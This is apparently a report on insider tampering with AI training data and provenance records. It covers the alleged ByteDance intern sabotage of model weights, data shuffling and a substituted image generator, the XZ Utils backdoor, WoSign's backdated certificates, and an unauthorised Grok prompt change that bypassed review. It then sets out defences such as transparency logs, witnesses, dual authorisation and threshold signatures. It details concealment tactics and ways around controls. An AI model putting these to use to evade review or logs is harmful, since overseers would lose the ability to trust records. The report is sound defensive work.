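| Period | June to July 2024 | About ten days | March to July 2024 |
| Method | Writing and altering code | Stopping or freezing a program | Altering model weights and training software, stopping processes |
| Affected | A team research project | One intern's experiments | LlamaGen and Goku |
| Motive | Allocation of resources | The other intern's behaviour | A shortage of GPUs for his own project |

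The colleagues' version is the most detailed, and people who worked on the projects have put their names to it. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) looked up three of them and found that two were joint first authors of Goku. They probably knew the project well, but no court is known to have ruled on their allegations.

ByteDance sued Tian in November 2024 for 8 million yuan in damages, 20,000 yuan in costs and a public apology. The court in Beijing's Haidian district awarded the company 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected its claims for 8 million yuan and an apology. According to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), Bloomberg saw a copy of the ruling and reported that Tian must also forfeit all his wages. Tian said the 500,000 yuan was equal to his three years of wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so it is unclear whether that sum already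 includes the forfeited wages. As of 16 October 2026, ByteDance's appeal was pending and the court had not published the judgment.

### Whether anyone altered a record

No public account of the case reports an altered provenance record. The closest is the former colleagues' allegation that an installation script replaced parts of PyTorch, a widely used software library for training models, and then restored each file's modification date, owner and permissions. Sorting the files by date would not have revealed the change, but comparing their hashes with those of the official PyTorch release, which the intern could not modify, would have.

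A similar comparison could have helped LlamaGen. It relied on a public language model to process text, and the colleagues allege that Tian added random noise to that model's weights and rescaled them to keep their overall magnitude the same. The trouble stopped when LlamaGen's author downloaded a fresh copy from Hugging Face, a public repository of models, but nobody worked out why at the time. Hashing the two copies would have shown that they differed.

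The target may have been training data rather than the weights. According to Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026), a retelling of the same document, the noise was added to stored files that the language model had produced from text for LlamaGen to train on.

Another alleged change would have passed any check of the data. When many processes train one model, the software shuffles the training examples and divides them among the processes. A shared starting number ensures that every process works from the same order. The colleagues found that someone had replaced this number with the current time in nanoseconds. Each process then shuffled the data differently, so some examples could come up repeatedly and others not at all. Every file would still match its manifest, because a manifest lists the files but not how the software reads them. Replaying the training run would also fail, since nobody could reproduce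 the order.

One of the colleagues' allegations concerns provenance more directly. Tian was developing an image generator, which colleagues tested every day on an internal server. They allege that the server was really running PixArt, an open-source generator, and that hidden code added the word "City" to every request so that nobody would get the same pictures from PixArt and notice the substitution. Testers had wondered why buildings kept appearing in the background. Tian allegedly supplied the software as a compiled program, which made the added word hard to find. A signature on that program would have shown who supplied it, but not which model it contained. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations when 凤凰网科技 published its comparison.

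Luck played a large part in the discovery. On 30 July 2024, while investigating another failure, a team member found the strange shuffling code on one machine. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. Tian said he had wanted to study the code. The next day a colleague found files in his personal directory that appeared to match months of unexplained faults. Until then, according to his colleagues, he had attended the meetings about those faults and adjusted his code in response to what the team planned to examine next. If so, he could follow the investigation, but there is no report that he could edit the login records.

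He may not strictly have been an authorised insider. On the podcast he said that the other intern had administrator rights and had therefore acted more openly than he did. This suggests that his own permissions did not cover stopping other people's jobs. The data engineer in the mushroom example, by contrast, had permission for every step.

### The signed XZ Utils releases

For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils, a program included in most Linux systems. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, which many investigators suspect belonged to the same operation, complained that Collin was slow and pressed him to share the work. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer with the authority to publish releases. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

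Jia Tan published XZ Utils 5.6.0 in February 2024 and 5.6.1 in March. Both contained a backdoor in the ordinary security sense of a hidden way into a computer. It affected SSH, the usual program for logging in to a Linux machine remotely, and could have let the attacker run commands on machines that used either version.

The developers of XZ Utils keep its source code in a public repository, where anyone can read every change. For each release, a maintainer packs the source into an archive and signs it. Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora build their packages from this archive. Jia Tan's archives contained an altered build script that was not in the repository. When a distribution compiled XZ Utils, the script extracted hidden code from two files that looked like test data and added it to the compiled program.

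The signatures on these archives were valid. Collin later confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed them, which Jia Tan was authorised to do as a maintainer. A distribution that checked the signature could correctly conclude that the archive came from an authorised maintainer and that nobody had changed it since it was signed.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on PostgreSQL, found the backdoor while measuring the database's performance. He noticed that failed SSH logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. He reported to the oss-security mailing list on 29 March 2024 that a login attempt took about 0.8 seconds with the new version and 0.3 without it. He also remembered an odd error from a memory-checking tool some weeks earlier. He first suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's package, then found that the backdoor was already in the archive Debian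 had received.

The first backdoored release was then about five weeks old and had reached mainly test versions and frequently updated editions of Linux. Freund might not have investigated if the attacker's code had run faster.

### Comparing the archive with the repository

Freund pointed out that the line that triggered the attack was in the signed archives but not in the repository. Anyone could have found it by comparing the two, though this would have taken some patience, because archives of this kind normally include scripts that other tools generate during packing. A reviewer would have had to notice, among many legitimate differences, that one generated script did not match the standard version.

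The comparison would have exposed only part of the change, because the two files with the hidden code were also in the repository, where Jia Tan had added them openly. A compression program needs damaged and unusual files for testing, so a block of unreadable data did not look out of place.

Jia Tan also wrote a false provenance record for the two files. When replacing them in March, Jia Tan explained in the repository's change history that the originals had come from random data on a local machine, and that the new ones used a fixed starting number so that they would be easier to reproduce. This sounds like good practice, but Jia Tan did not include the program that had supposedly generated the files, so nobody could run it and compare the results. The change history accurately preserved the explanation and the name of the account that wrote it.

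### Reproducible builds

Reproducible builds partly remedy this kind of gap in software. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy of the program. Ordinary builds often fail this test for mundane reasons, such as a date stamped into the file or a list whose order changes each time. Developers at Debian and elsewhere have spent years removing such differences.

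When a build is reproducible, several people can compile the program independently and compare hashes. If an insider adds code during compilation, their hash won't match the others. To hide the change, the insider would have to tamper with everyone's computers or with the source.

Reproducible builds would not have stopped the XZ Utils backdoor if everyone had started from the signed archive. Every rebuild would have used the same altered script and produced the same backdoored program, with matching hashes. The rebuild has to start from the repository and reproduce the archive as well. Doing this would have exposed the tampering, because the reproduced archive would not have matched Jia Tan's.

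Jia Tan could have avoided the mismatch by putting the altered script in the repository. That would have been riskier, because the change would have appeared in a public history that Collin and others read. Rebuilding from source can therefore force an insider to make a malicious change where other people may see it, but it doesn't prevent the change.

### Rebuilding a dataset from its sources

The equivalent for training data would be to rebuild the dataset from its original sources. A second team would obtain the sources independently, apply the same selection, cleaning and labelling steps, and compare the result with the dataset the developer plans to use. If the team took the sources from the insider's server, it would repeat the mistake of starting from the signed archive.

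If the insider relabelled the 48 trucks as cars before the team built its Merkle tree, a second engineer who compared the dataset with Parineh's original collection would still find the 48 changed labels, because the insider never controlled the originals.

The insider could instead write the 48 changes into the recipe as corrections. The two datasets would then match, but the recipe would list 48 recordings to relabel, and a reviewer could ask for evidence for the changes.

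A rebuild does not help if the source itself is false. In the mushroom example, it would restore the death cap's label from the herbarium's records, but it would also download the same photographs from the invented Northern Fungus Archive.

Datasets are also harder to rebuild than programs, partly because their sources keep changing. About two-thirds of the captioned images that Carlini and colleagues tried to download again were missing or had changed. In a dataset of millions, a few hundred poisoned images would be easy to overlook among the mismatches with innocent causes. An archived copy of the sources solves this problem if somebody other than the insider made and keeps it.

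Human judgements can't be rerun like a program. Suppose a second group of annotators labels 10,000 recordings and disagrees with the first group on 5% of them. An insider's 48 false labels would not stand out among 500 honest differences. Comparing the dataset with the labels as the first annotators entered them would be better, provided the insider could not edit that original record. Some sources, such as users' private conversations, can't go to an outside team, and a developer may have had to delete others.

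Rebuilding everything may also cost too much, but a random sample can be enough to detect tampering. If an engineer rebuilds 1% of the 9,600 vehicle recordings, the chance of including at least one of the 48 false labels is 1 − 0.99⁴⁸, or about 38%. Rebuilding 5% (480 recordings) raises the chance to about 91%. This works only if the insider doesn't know the sample in advance and somebody investigates even a single mismatch rather than dismissing it as a slip. An attack that needs only two or three false records would probably escape detection.

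### Cases that never come to light

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Nobody has publicly accused him of tampering with data or models. His job gave him legitimate access to the company's offices and internal tools, though the complaint says he had no authority to enter that room. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026).

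A later Reuters report in The Indian Express is more relevant to tampering. Three people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that employees often modified the isolated environments where researchers test new models, and that the company did not always check those changes for security problems. OpenAI said it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

Case reports can't show how often insiders tamper with training data, because the known cases mostly surfaced when something visibly went wrong. Training runs crashed at ByteDance, and logins slowed down on Freund's machine. At another Beijing company, an engineer deleted 89 terabytes of files, including training material, with a command that ran for 17 hours before anyone stopped it, according to 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026). Unauthorised prompt changes at xAI became known after users saw the chatbot's strange answers. The 48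 flipped labels, by contrast, caused no crashes and left overall accuracy almost unchanged.

Companies may also keep quiet about what they find. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 and commented publicly in October, once rumours were circulating. The four known incidents could be all that occurred, or they could be 1% of 400, and the reports contain no evidence that favours either figure.

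A developer could estimate its detection rate by having a few trusted people plant harmless false records and counting how many the usual checks find. If the checks found 2 out of 20, the developer would know not to be reassured when they found no tampering. The estimate would apply only to tampering that resembled the planted records, and a patient insider might do something the testers had not thought of.

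## Anchoring records in outside logs, and the backdated WoSign certificates

The insiders at ByteDance and in XZ Utils were discovered mostly by luck, but WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, was caught partly through a public record designed to expose such misconduct. A certificate authority signs the certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached the genuine website. In 2016 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found that WoSign had backdated some of its certificates. WoSign wrote both the certificate and the date, so it was in much the same position as the data engineer who could edit the labels and sign the manifest.

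### Sixty-two certificates dated on a Sunday

Industry rules banned new certificates that used SHA-1, an ageing hash function, from 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by rejecting any SHA-1 certificate with a start date on or after that day. According to Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom*, the certificate authority chooses the start date, and the cryptography doesn't tie it to the day of signing. An authority could therefore sign a SHA-1 certificate in 2016 and date it December 2015, and browsers would accept it. Some companies still wanted SHA-1 certificates because their older equipment couldn't handle the hash function that replaced it.

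Mozilla's investigators found 62 WoSign certificates dated Sunday 20 December 2015. Nearly all the other certificates of this type had dates on working days and times in office hours, with a gap for lunch, which suggests that WoSign's staff issued them by hand. The times on the 62 were scattered across the day and night.

Six of them contained better evidence: a timestamp from Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs. Chrome gave this class of certificate a special display only if it included such timestamps. The authority gets the timestamp from a log and puts it in the certificate before signing it, so WoSign must have signed each of the six after the log issued its timestamp. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* lists the times.

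| Website | Log timestamp | Full days after the certificate's own date |
|---|---|---|
| modai.cc | 31 December 2015 | 10 |
| passport.huayingjuhe.com | 31 December 2015 | 11 |
| puxbao.com | 31 December 2015 | 11 |
| yffsc.com | 4 January 2016 | 15 |
| congfubao.com | 5 January 2016 | 15 |
| my.xbniao.com | 18 January 2016 | 28 |

WoSign had issued 898 certificates of this class with log timestamps. The gap between a certificate's stated issue date and its log timestamp was usually under 3 hours and, apart from these six, never more than 51 hours. The timestamps therefore met both conditions that the mushroom pipeline's evidence failed to meet: WoSign couldn't write them, and a certificate really issued on 20 December would have had a different one.

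WoSign admitted that it should not have issued these six, blaming delays and a software bug. It made the same admission about two others, which a researcher had obtained in July 2016 by changing a setting in another company's certificate service. It insisted that it had properly issued the other 54 in 2015. SHA-1 was still allowed on 31 December, which weakens the evidence from the six. The log timestamps proved a breach of the ban in only three of the 62 cases.

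For the rest, Mozilla had to rely on circumstantial evidence. Many of the certificates had a counterpart for the same website that used the newer hash function and was dated 2016. Two more certificates came from StartCom, an Israeli authority that WoSign had bought without disclosing it. StartCom had issued them to Tyro, an Australian payments company, with the same date of 20 December. One of them appeared in a public log on 8 June 2016, the day after Tyro's previous certificate expired. The log entry shows that the certificate existed by 8 June, but not whether it existed in December. Mozilla inferred that it was backdated because StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade on 20 December, the certificate's format was unusual, and Tyro normally renewed about a month before expiry.

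On 7 October, Mozilla's lead investigator reported that WoSign had eventually admitted to backdating 64 certificates (Markham, 2016, *WoSign*). The company had created a route for issuing backdated certificates and used it deliberately for some of them, while bugs had triggered it for others. Its chief executive had approved the Tyro certificates.

### Linking timestamps together

Mozilla's proof depended on the log operators having recorded the time honestly. A corrupt operator could also have sold WoSign a false December timestamp. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, had proposed a way to limit what such an operator could fake. They compared it to a laboratory notebook with sewn-in pages and no blanks, where nobody can insert an entry later.

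A client sends the timestamping service a hash of a document, which keeps the document itself private. For the nth request, the service returns a signed certificate

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ, Lₙ),

where tₙ is the time, idₙ identifies the client and yₙ is the hash. The last item links the certificate to the previous request:

Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁)),

where H is a hash function. Since Lₙ₋₁ contains a hash of the link before it, each certificate depends on all the earlier ones. Once the next request arrives, the service tells the client who made it.

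Suppose a data team submits the hash of a dataset in March as request 501, and a law firm makes request 502 and receives a certificate that contains the dataset's hash. In June an insider changes the dataset and persuades the service to issue a new certificate 501 with the March date. Anyone who suspects this can ask the law firm for its certificate, which still contains the old hash. To avoid detection, the insider would have to find a second dataset that fits the existing links, which means breaking the hash function. The service can't give a certificate a future date either, because it would need hashes from requests it has not yet received.

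Haber and Stornetta identified one remaining attack, in which the service invents a whole chain of clients and certificates, long enough to exhaust anyone who checks it. Publishing the latest hash widely makes this much harder. If the hash is printed in a newspaper, a forger would have to replace the copy in every library that kept it. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) reports that a company called Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, and includes photographs from 2018 of Haber holding a copy of the New York Times with the current hash in it.

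Haber and Stornetta's second scheme has no central service. Instead, a random-number generator seeded with the document's hash picks k clients, who must each sign the time. If a fraction ε of clients is dishonest, a forger needs about ε⁻ᵏ attempts to find a hash that selects only dishonest ones. With half the clients dishonest and k = 20, that is about a million attempts. Haber and Stornetta note that each attempt also needs a plausible document, but someone with a large dataset could easily produce one by changing an unimportant byte. With k = 100, the forger would need about 10³⁰ attempts, which is too many to be feasible.

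If someone breaks the hash function, every timestamp that depends on it becomes doubtful. Haber and Stornetta propose timestamping the old certificates again with a better function before that happens. A developer who keeps training records for many years would need to do the same.

### Proofs from a tree of eight records

Checking a chain can mean following many links. Certificate Transparency instead uses a Merkle tree, which can be checked with a short proof. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe public logs that let anyone audit both the certificate authorities and the logs themselves. They intend for browsers to eventually refuse certificates that aren't in a log.

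Take a log with eight entries and hash them in pairs, as with the mushroom records.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |
| Pairs | h12, h34, h56, h78 |
| Fours | h1234, h5678 |
| Root | the hash of h1234 and h5678 |

An inclusion proof lets a verifier check that an entry is in the tree without needing the other entries. For entry 3, the log operator supplies three hashes, h4, h12 and h5678. The verifier computes h3 from the entry, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result equals the published root, entry 3 is in the log.

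Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A tree of eight entries (2³) therefore needs a proof of three hashes, and a tree of a billion entries (just under 2³⁰) needs about 30. At 32 bytes each, 30 hashes take up 960 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the log had six entries yesterday, and an auditor kept the root, which was the hash of h1234 and h56. Today the log has eight, and the operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor first combines h1234 with h56, which should give yesterday's root. Combining h56 with h78 then gives h5678, and combining h1234 with h5678 should give today's root.

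If the operator has changed entry 2 overnight, h1234 has changed too. Yesterday's root and today's root then require different values of h1234, so no single set of three hashes passes both tests unless somebody has broken the hash function.

A developer would normally use two trees. The first covers the training records, and its root identifies one version of the dataset. That root becomes an entry in the second tree, which belongs to the log, next to entries for earlier versions or from other organisations. The 30-hash proof for a billion-record dataset shows that a training example belongs to a version, and a second proof shows that the version is in the log.

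### Two histories from one log

A log operator can still cheat by keeping two trees and showing them to different groups, which is called a split view or equivocation. Suppose the operator is working with an insider, or the insider administers the log. Auditors see the root of the honest dataset at entry 7, while the training team sees the root of the tampered dataset there. Both trees are append-only, so all the proofs succeed for both groups.

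If a log's operator shows an auditor and a trainer different versions of the log, they can detect it by comparing the roots they received for the same log size. The operator signed both roots, so they can also prove the cheating to others. Fasllija, in *The Role OF VDRs in the VC Ecosystem*, calls this comparison gossiping. It happens after the fact and needs many participants. The alternative is witnessing, in which trusted third parties check a log's consistency before anyone relies on it, but this depends on the witnesses being available and honest.

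A witness needs to store only the latest root it has signed, which in the example covers six entries. When the operator presents a root for eight, the witness asks for a consistency proof, checks it, signs the new root and stores that instead. If the operator later presents the root of the other eight-entry tree, the witness refuses to sign because it has already signed a different root for that size. The training team accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

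If there are n witnesses and a root needs q signatures, two conflicting roots need 2q signatures between them, so at least 2q − n witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses, one dishonest witness can be enough to sustain a split view if the threshold is three, while a threshold of four raises that number to three. However, with the higher threshold, the log stops whenever two witnesses are offline.

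The number of witnesses matters only if different people control them. If the developer's infrastructure team runs all five, one administrator may be able to sign with every key.

### Who can tell that an entry is false

Witnesses check a log's structure, not whether its entries are true. *Transparency Logs*, from transparency.dev, describes who can check the entries in several existing logs.

| Log | What an entry contains | Who can check it |
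|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | A website's certificate | The owner of the website's domain |
| Go's module database | A software module, its version and hash | Anyone can check that a version has only one hash |
| Sigstore | An identity, a certificate and a signature | The owner of the identity |

Sigstore is a service for signing software. Its log helps developers notice when somebody else has signed a program in their name. The log would not have helped with XZ Utils, because Jia Tan both owned the identity and made the signatures, and so had no reason to report them.

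For a training dataset, anyone could check that each version has only one root, as with Go's database. If the log also listed the sources of the data, a source could check what was attributed to it. The herbarium could object to mushroom photographs attributed to it that it had never supplied, but not to those attributed to the invented Northern Fungus Archive.

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is a more general design. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) define it for software in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, but say it applies to statements about any supply chain, which would include statements about datasets. The Internet Engineering Task Force issued the document as RFC 9943 in June 2026.

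In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement, such as "version 4 of the mushroom dataset has this root". A transparency service checks the statement against its registration policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the statement is in the log. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt without a network connection, so the offline Raspberry Pi could check that a publisher had logged a knowledge pack.

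The registration policy can cover the statement's issuer and subject, but the service treats the statement itself as opaque, and the issuer may encrypt it. A policy could therefore reject a statement from an engineer who has no authority over the dataset, but it would accept a false correction from the authorised engineer. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable". They leave open how participants learn of changes, so a developer has to arrange that separately.

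Some AI security proposals from 2026 use similar components for other purposes. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that signs a manifest each time a language model requests an outside tool, and records accepted manifests in a Merkle log. The system rejected more than 98.7% of manifests that were expired, malformed, replayed or against policy. However, the paper assumes that the attacker never has the signing key, and explicitly excludes insider attacks and compromised auditors. *Introducing the LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI) for Trustworthy AI* (Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh, 2026) proposes a "Verifiable Root of Trust" against threats such as altered model weights and unsafe files from public registries. The acoustic researchers' signed Merkle tree is closer to what a dataset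 needs, and a developer could extend it by sending the root to an outside log before training.

### Lodging a dataset's root before training

For the mushroom dataset, an arrangement might work as follows.

1. Every evening, the labelling tool sends the log a root covering that day's labels. Someone outside the data team administers the tool. Haber and Stornetta suggested the same routine for a company's daily documents, because it costs one timestamp a day and still protects each document.
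2. When an engineer corrects a label, the new version gets its own number and root. The engineer also lodges a signed statement of which record changed and why.
3. Before a run, the training team computes the root from the files it is about to load. It refuses to train unless that root is in the log under the expected version number, with enough witness signatures.
4. An auditor who doesn't report to the data team regularly collects every root for the dataset and compares each version with the one before. This requires the old leaf hashes and an archived copy of the data.

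If the data engineer did the first step alone, they could tamper first and lodge the commitment afterwards. As with the trucks, the commitment has to come before the tampering, so the step can't depend on the engineer.

An engineer could also log two roots on the same day, one for the honest dataset and one for the tampered dataset, and later produce whichever is convenient. Both would have genuine timestamps and valid inclusion proofs. Someone could detect this by checking the log for two roots with the same version number, but not if the log held only hashes with no names attached.

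The training team's check also has a gap. A root in the log shows that a dataset existed, but not that a model was trained on it, so someone who controls the training machines could verify one dataset and load another. Some systems have the hardware sign the log entry to close this gap.

Including the log's latest root in a manifest also shows that nobody completed the manifest before that root existed, just as WoSign could not have signed its certificates before receiving the log's timestamps. Lodging the manifest sets the latest possible time. If the root dates from Monday evening and the manifest was lodged on Tuesday evening, somebody completed it between those times, but the photographs and labels in it could be much older.

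### False entries and unwatched logs

An entry in an honestly run log proves that a particular set of bytes existed by a particular time, so an insider cannot later change the data or the provenance record and still match the entry. Logging does not correct a label that was already false when someone submitted it.

Haber and Stornetta said their method suits documents that are "tamper-unpredictable". They had in mind a company that produces many documents, a few of which later turn out to be incriminating. By the time anyone knows which ones to alter, the company has already timestamped them all. Someone who poisons training data knows from the start which labels to falsify, so the poisoning doesn't fit this description, but the cover-up may. An engineer who relabelled the death cap in March may not think about the provenance record until the classifier makes somebody ill in September, and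 by then the log has held the record's hash for six months.

Someone also has to read the log. The last of the six contradictory WoSign certificates was signed in January 2016, and all six had contained their log timestamps since they were signed, but Mozilla did not publish its investigation until that autumn. Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign and missed several other problems.

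The penalties show how hard it is to avoid relying on an insider's own dates. According to Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016), Firefox would reject certificates from the two companies with a start date after 21 October 2016. Mozilla acknowledged that WoSign could evade this by backdating again, and threatened to revoke all trust permanently if anyone discovered further backdating. WoSign had earlier invited browsers, on Mozilla's bug tracker, to distrust any certificate it issued after 5 July 2016 without a log timestamp, but a certificate falsely dated 4 July would have been exempt.

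Google (2016) relied less on WoSign's dates. Chrome would still trust the older certificates for a time, but only if they complied with its Certificate Transparency policy or belonged to a limited set of known customers. Mozilla's proposal would have readmitted WoSign to Firefox only if it put log timestamps in every certificate, including one from a log run by Google and one from another log that neither WoSign nor StartCom controlled. A developer who introduces logging only for new datasets will face the same problem, because an insider can claim that a tampered dataset is old. The training team can avoid this by requiring a log entry for every dataset, whatever date its own records give.

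## Requiring a second approver, and the prompt changes at xAI

An approval rule is supposed to block a change until a second person agrees to it, whereas a log only records the change afterwards. In May 2025, an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, bypassed such a rule for the company's chatbot, Grok.

### Unauthorised changes to Grok's prompt

Grok is a chatbot that answers questions on the social network X. Like most chatbots, it follows a system prompt, instructions that the developer places before each conversation. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt behind Grok's replies on X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok then repeatedly brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users had asked about something else.

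VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reports xAI's statement that a change to Grok's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. xAI said its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident." The company promised further checks to stop employees changing the prompt without a review, and began publishing its prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on each change. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident in February.

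*xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out that xAI did not disclose who made the May change or how. The remedy depends on how the change got past review. If the employee wrote directly to the live system, xAI could make that system load prompts only from reviewed files. If an administrator switched the review off, changing the review settings should also require a second person's approval. Neither measure would help if a colleague approved the change without reading it.

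The change at xAI was to a system prompt rather than training data, so it was not data poisoning. Because it gave new instructions to a finished model, its effects showed the same day and stopped once xAI reversed it, whereas a model trained on false labels has to be retrained after somebody corrects them. The case tests the approval rule under unusually easy conditions, because a second person can read a whole prompt in a few minutes and the public sees the results of a bad one almost immediately.

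Publishing the prompts helps only if the published text is the one Grok is using. In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic remarks, a retrospective on the incident quoted a line from the prompt blamed for them. The software developer Simon Willison noted that this line appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended updating the page automatically whenever a new prompt went live. When copying is manual, an employee who can bypass a review can presumably also leave the changed prompt unpublished.

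xAI was still more open than its main competitors. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), from a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, found in November that xAI regularly released Grok's full prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their most advanced systems.

### Separate roles and dual authorisation

A developer can make tampering harder for an insider by dividing jobs among different people, a rule called separation of duty that Clark and Wilson borrowed from accounting. For example, the engineer who corrects mushroom labels would not hold the key that signs the manifest. NIST includes this rule in its catalogue of security measures, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), and adds that the people who administer access to a system should not also administer its audit logs.

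Dual authorisation requires two people to approve the same action. The catalogue contains several versions, which NIST's August 2025 update left unchanged.

| Control | What needs two people | Possible use for training data |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2) | Privileged commands, or other actions the organisation chooses | Signing a manifest |
| CM-5(4) | Changes to the system components and information it chooses | Correcting a label, or adding a source to the allowlist |
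| AU-9(5) | Moving or deleting the audit records it chooses | Removing an entry from the log of changes |

The organisation decides what each control covers. A developer could require two people to approve deleting an audit record and still let one person change the death cap's label in the training data.

The control on changes, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, also requires approvers to have the skill to judge whether changes are "correct implementations of approved changes". An approver applying this standard would catch an engineer who had approval to correct record 2 but also altered record 3. If the approved request was itself a false correction of record 2, the change would pass, because the engineer implemented it as approved.

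NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI but has not yet said whether developers should use dual authorisation for training data. A January 2026 outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) described as incomplete, lists the basic access and change controls but not their two-person versions. The part for AI developers was still a proposal in October 2026, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*.

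### The SLSA source track

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public specification for protecting software from tampering, is more definite about who must review what. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) released in November, added a "source track" covering how people write, review and manage source code. SLSA's *Source* divides it into four levels:

1. The organisation keeps its source under version control, so that each revision has a fixed identity.
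2. The system preserves the history of changes and issues a record of who made each one, when and how.
3. The system continuously enforces the organisation's own technical rules.
4. Two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch, meaning a line of development that the organisation has chosen to guard.

The author of a change may count as one of the two people at Level 4. Both must be humans whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. They have to approve the final revision, so an author can't get approval and then add another edit. Approval for one branch does not apply to another, and reviewers must see clearly what the change will do.

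A developer could keep a dataset's labels, allowlist and processing code in a repository that follows these rules. The data engineer could then no longer approve the false correction alone. But the rules don't cover the machines that use the repository's contents. If the training cluster also accepts files from an engineer's own directory, the engineer can change those files instead. Similarly, Level 4 would have stopped the change at xAI only if Grok could not load a prompt from outside the repository.

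The specification makes an exception for a "trusted robot", an automated program that may merge changes without two reviewers. No single person may be able to influence the program's identity or code, but its input may come from anywhere. Suppose a robot imports new photographs every night from the sources on the allowlist. Once the invented Northern Fungus Archive is on the list, the insider can add mislabelled photographs of death caps to the archive's website, and the robot will import them without any change to its code.

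Administrators are another weak point, since they can alter both the history and the security rules. When an organisation has to remove material for legal or privacy reasons, SLSA recommends that the system require an administrator and a second trusted person, but does not make this mandatory. If someone turns a rule off temporarily, the organisation can claim to have enforced it only from the first protected revision after it was turned back on. Anyone who relies on the dataset would therefore need to check when the current period of enforcement began.

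### Splitting a signing key

An approval button relies on software to enforce the approval rule, whereas a threshold signature enforces it cryptographically. It divides a private key among n people so that any k of them can sign together, but fewer than k cannot.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to divide a secret. To share the number 7 so that any two of three people can recover it, the secret's owner draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person a different point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the 7. One point reveals nothing about the secret, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. To require k people instead of two, the owner uses a curve that takes k points to determine. Real systems do the same with very large numbers and arithmetic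 that wraps around, like hours on a clock.

In a threshold signature scheme, each participant uses a share of the key to produce part of a signature, and software combines any k parts into one that anyone can check with the usual public key. Nobody has to reassemble the key. If a dataset's manifest needs three of five signers, one insider cannot sign a false version alone, and the team can still work when two signers are away. Any three signers can block a release by refusing to sign. If all five had to sign, one person's illness or holiday could hold up the whole project.

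The signature proves that three shares were used, not that three people read the manifest. As with a log's witnesses, an administrator who runs every signer's server may be able to sign alone. Whoever created the shares may also be able to, if that person kept copies.

### How two approvers stop being independent

Suppose one person in 1,000 is corrupt. If a change needs two approvers and their honesty is independent, the chance that both are corrupt is

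1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

A third independent approver would reduce this to one in a billion. Nobody knows the real proportion of corrupt employees, but the exact figure matters less than the fact that the probabilities multiply. If the two approvers are not independent, the second factor is the probability that the second approver lets a bad change through given that the first is corrupt, which can be far higher than 1 in 1,000.

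Deference is probably the most common reason, and it doesn't require bribery. A junior engineer may be reluctant to question the person who designed the dataset, and a busy colleague may approve a long change after reading only the title. If the second person approves half of all requests without looking, a bad change gets through about once in 2,000 cases instead of once in a million.

The insider may also be able to choose the approver. In a team of 100 people who can all approve changes, a corrupt engineer has 99 colleagues to pick from. If each colleague independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one of them is corrupt is 1 − 0.999⁹⁹, or about 9%. The engineer would still have to find that person, but could instead pick the colleague who reviews changes least carefully. Assigning reviewers at random removes the choice, provided the engineer can't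 cancel and resubmit a request until it goes to a preferred reviewer.

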